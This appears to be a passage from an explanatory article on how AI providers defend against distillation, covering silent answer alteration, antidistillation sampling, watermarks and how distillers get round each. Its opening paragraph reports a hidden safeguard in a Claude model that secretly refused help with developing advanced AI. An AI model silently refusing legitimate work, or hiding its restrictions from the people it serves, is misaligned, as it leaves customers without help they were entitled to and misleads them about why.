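Anthropic has already tried silent intervention, though for a different purpose. The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that caused the dispute of June 2026 restricted help with developing advanced AI, and nobody described it as a defence against distillation. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that researchers learned of it only from the model's 319-page system card. Anthropic then ended the secrecy but kept the restriction. The episode suggests that customers may object more to secrecy than to refusal. A company that secretly altered its answers to suspected distillers would face the same objection whenever it wrongly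 suspected a customer.

A less harmful kind of alteration targets what a distiller records. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples, revealed when the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, leaked. In one, the API silently added descriptions of nonexistent tools to the instructions Claude received. Presumably, a model trained on recordings of these sessions would learn about the imaginary tools, while the customer's own work would be largely unaffected. The other replaced the reasoning between tool uses with a summary. Such measures lose their value once they leak, because a distiller who knows about the false tools can filter them out.

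### Answers that are hard to learn from

Researchers have tried to design answers that remain useful to readers but make poor training data. If this worked, a provider could give these answers to everyone and would not need to identify the distillers.

The best-known method is antidistillation sampling, which Yash Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025. It changes the probabilities of the tokens a model might write next, favouring those that would mislead a student. In its simplest form, each token receives the weight

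p × e^(λh)

Here p is the token's ordinary probability, h is an estimate of how much learning the token would harm a student, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, and λh is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Their weights are 0.60 and 0.66, so their probabilities become about 48 and 52 percent, which makes the second token more likely than the first.

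To estimate h, the provider uses a small student model of its own. It shifts that model's parameters slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the skill, then looks at which tokens become more likely. Training on those tokens should push a distiller's student in the same direction, if the two students are similar enough. The provider has to repeat this estimate for every token its main model generates, which adds to the cost of running that model.

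Libon and colleagues report that, on grade-school maths, the method reduced a student model's accuracy by about 40 percent at settings that reduced the original model's accuracy by about 20 percent. Both figures are relative, and honest customers get the full 20 percent reduction. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10 percent reduction would probably be too much for a commercial product.

The benefit also shrinks when the distiller makes a modest effort. Libon and colleagues found that the altered traces contained repetitive passages, and that cleaning up the text recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. Doubling the number of requests, so that the distiller could replace wrong answers, recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy at the three weakest settings they tested.

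They argue that any fair test should allow these extra requests, because honest customers need them too. If the defence leaves a model correct 70 percent of the time, and repeated attempts are independent, a customer needs an average of 1.4 attempts to get a correct answer. A distiller who averages no more attempts than that doesn't look unusual. At the stronger settings, this allowance restored almost all of the student's accuracy.

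The result also depended on whether customers could supply the opening of the model's answer, a feature that some APIs offer. When they could, the defence lost nearly all its effect at larger numbers of requests. Anthropic removed this feature starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Later reinforcement learning weakens the method further. Javaheri and colleagues trained students on answers altered at three strengths. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two lower strengths almost caught up with one that had learned from unaltered answers. The damage lasted only at the highest strength, where the original model had lost 86 percent of its accuracy and would have been useless to customers.

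Newer methods try to make the changes harder to notice. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling can leave broken phrases in its traces or switch to another language partway through an English answer. It proposes a method that produces cleaner text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only the sentences that most influence the rest of the reasoning. Student models trained on its altered traces did worse than those trained on ordinary ones.

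Inconspicuous changes are harder to filter out, but a determined distiller may still get around them. *The Distillation Game* argues that researchers should test defences against students that adapt, for example by giving more weight to the traces that teach them most. Libon and colleagues point out that most published tests, including the one in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, assume a distiller who asks each question once and trains on whatever answer comes back.

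A provider can also alter its answers to help with attribution. It can embed a statistical watermark, a pattern in word choice that a student model may pick up, and later check a rival's model for the same pattern. The answers remain useful for training, so a watermark doesn't prevent distillation, but it could provide evidence even when the distiller bought the answers from a relay. Javaheri and colleagues note that rephrasing the text often removes such patterns.

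They doubt that any general defence applied to one answer at a time can succeed, because a researcher and a distiller may need exactly the same information. If an answer explains a proof clearly enough for a researcher to follow, a student model can probably learn from it too. They recommend defences that analyse groups of related requests while a campaign is still running, but acknowledge that these groups are hard to find when distillers spread their requests over many accounts.
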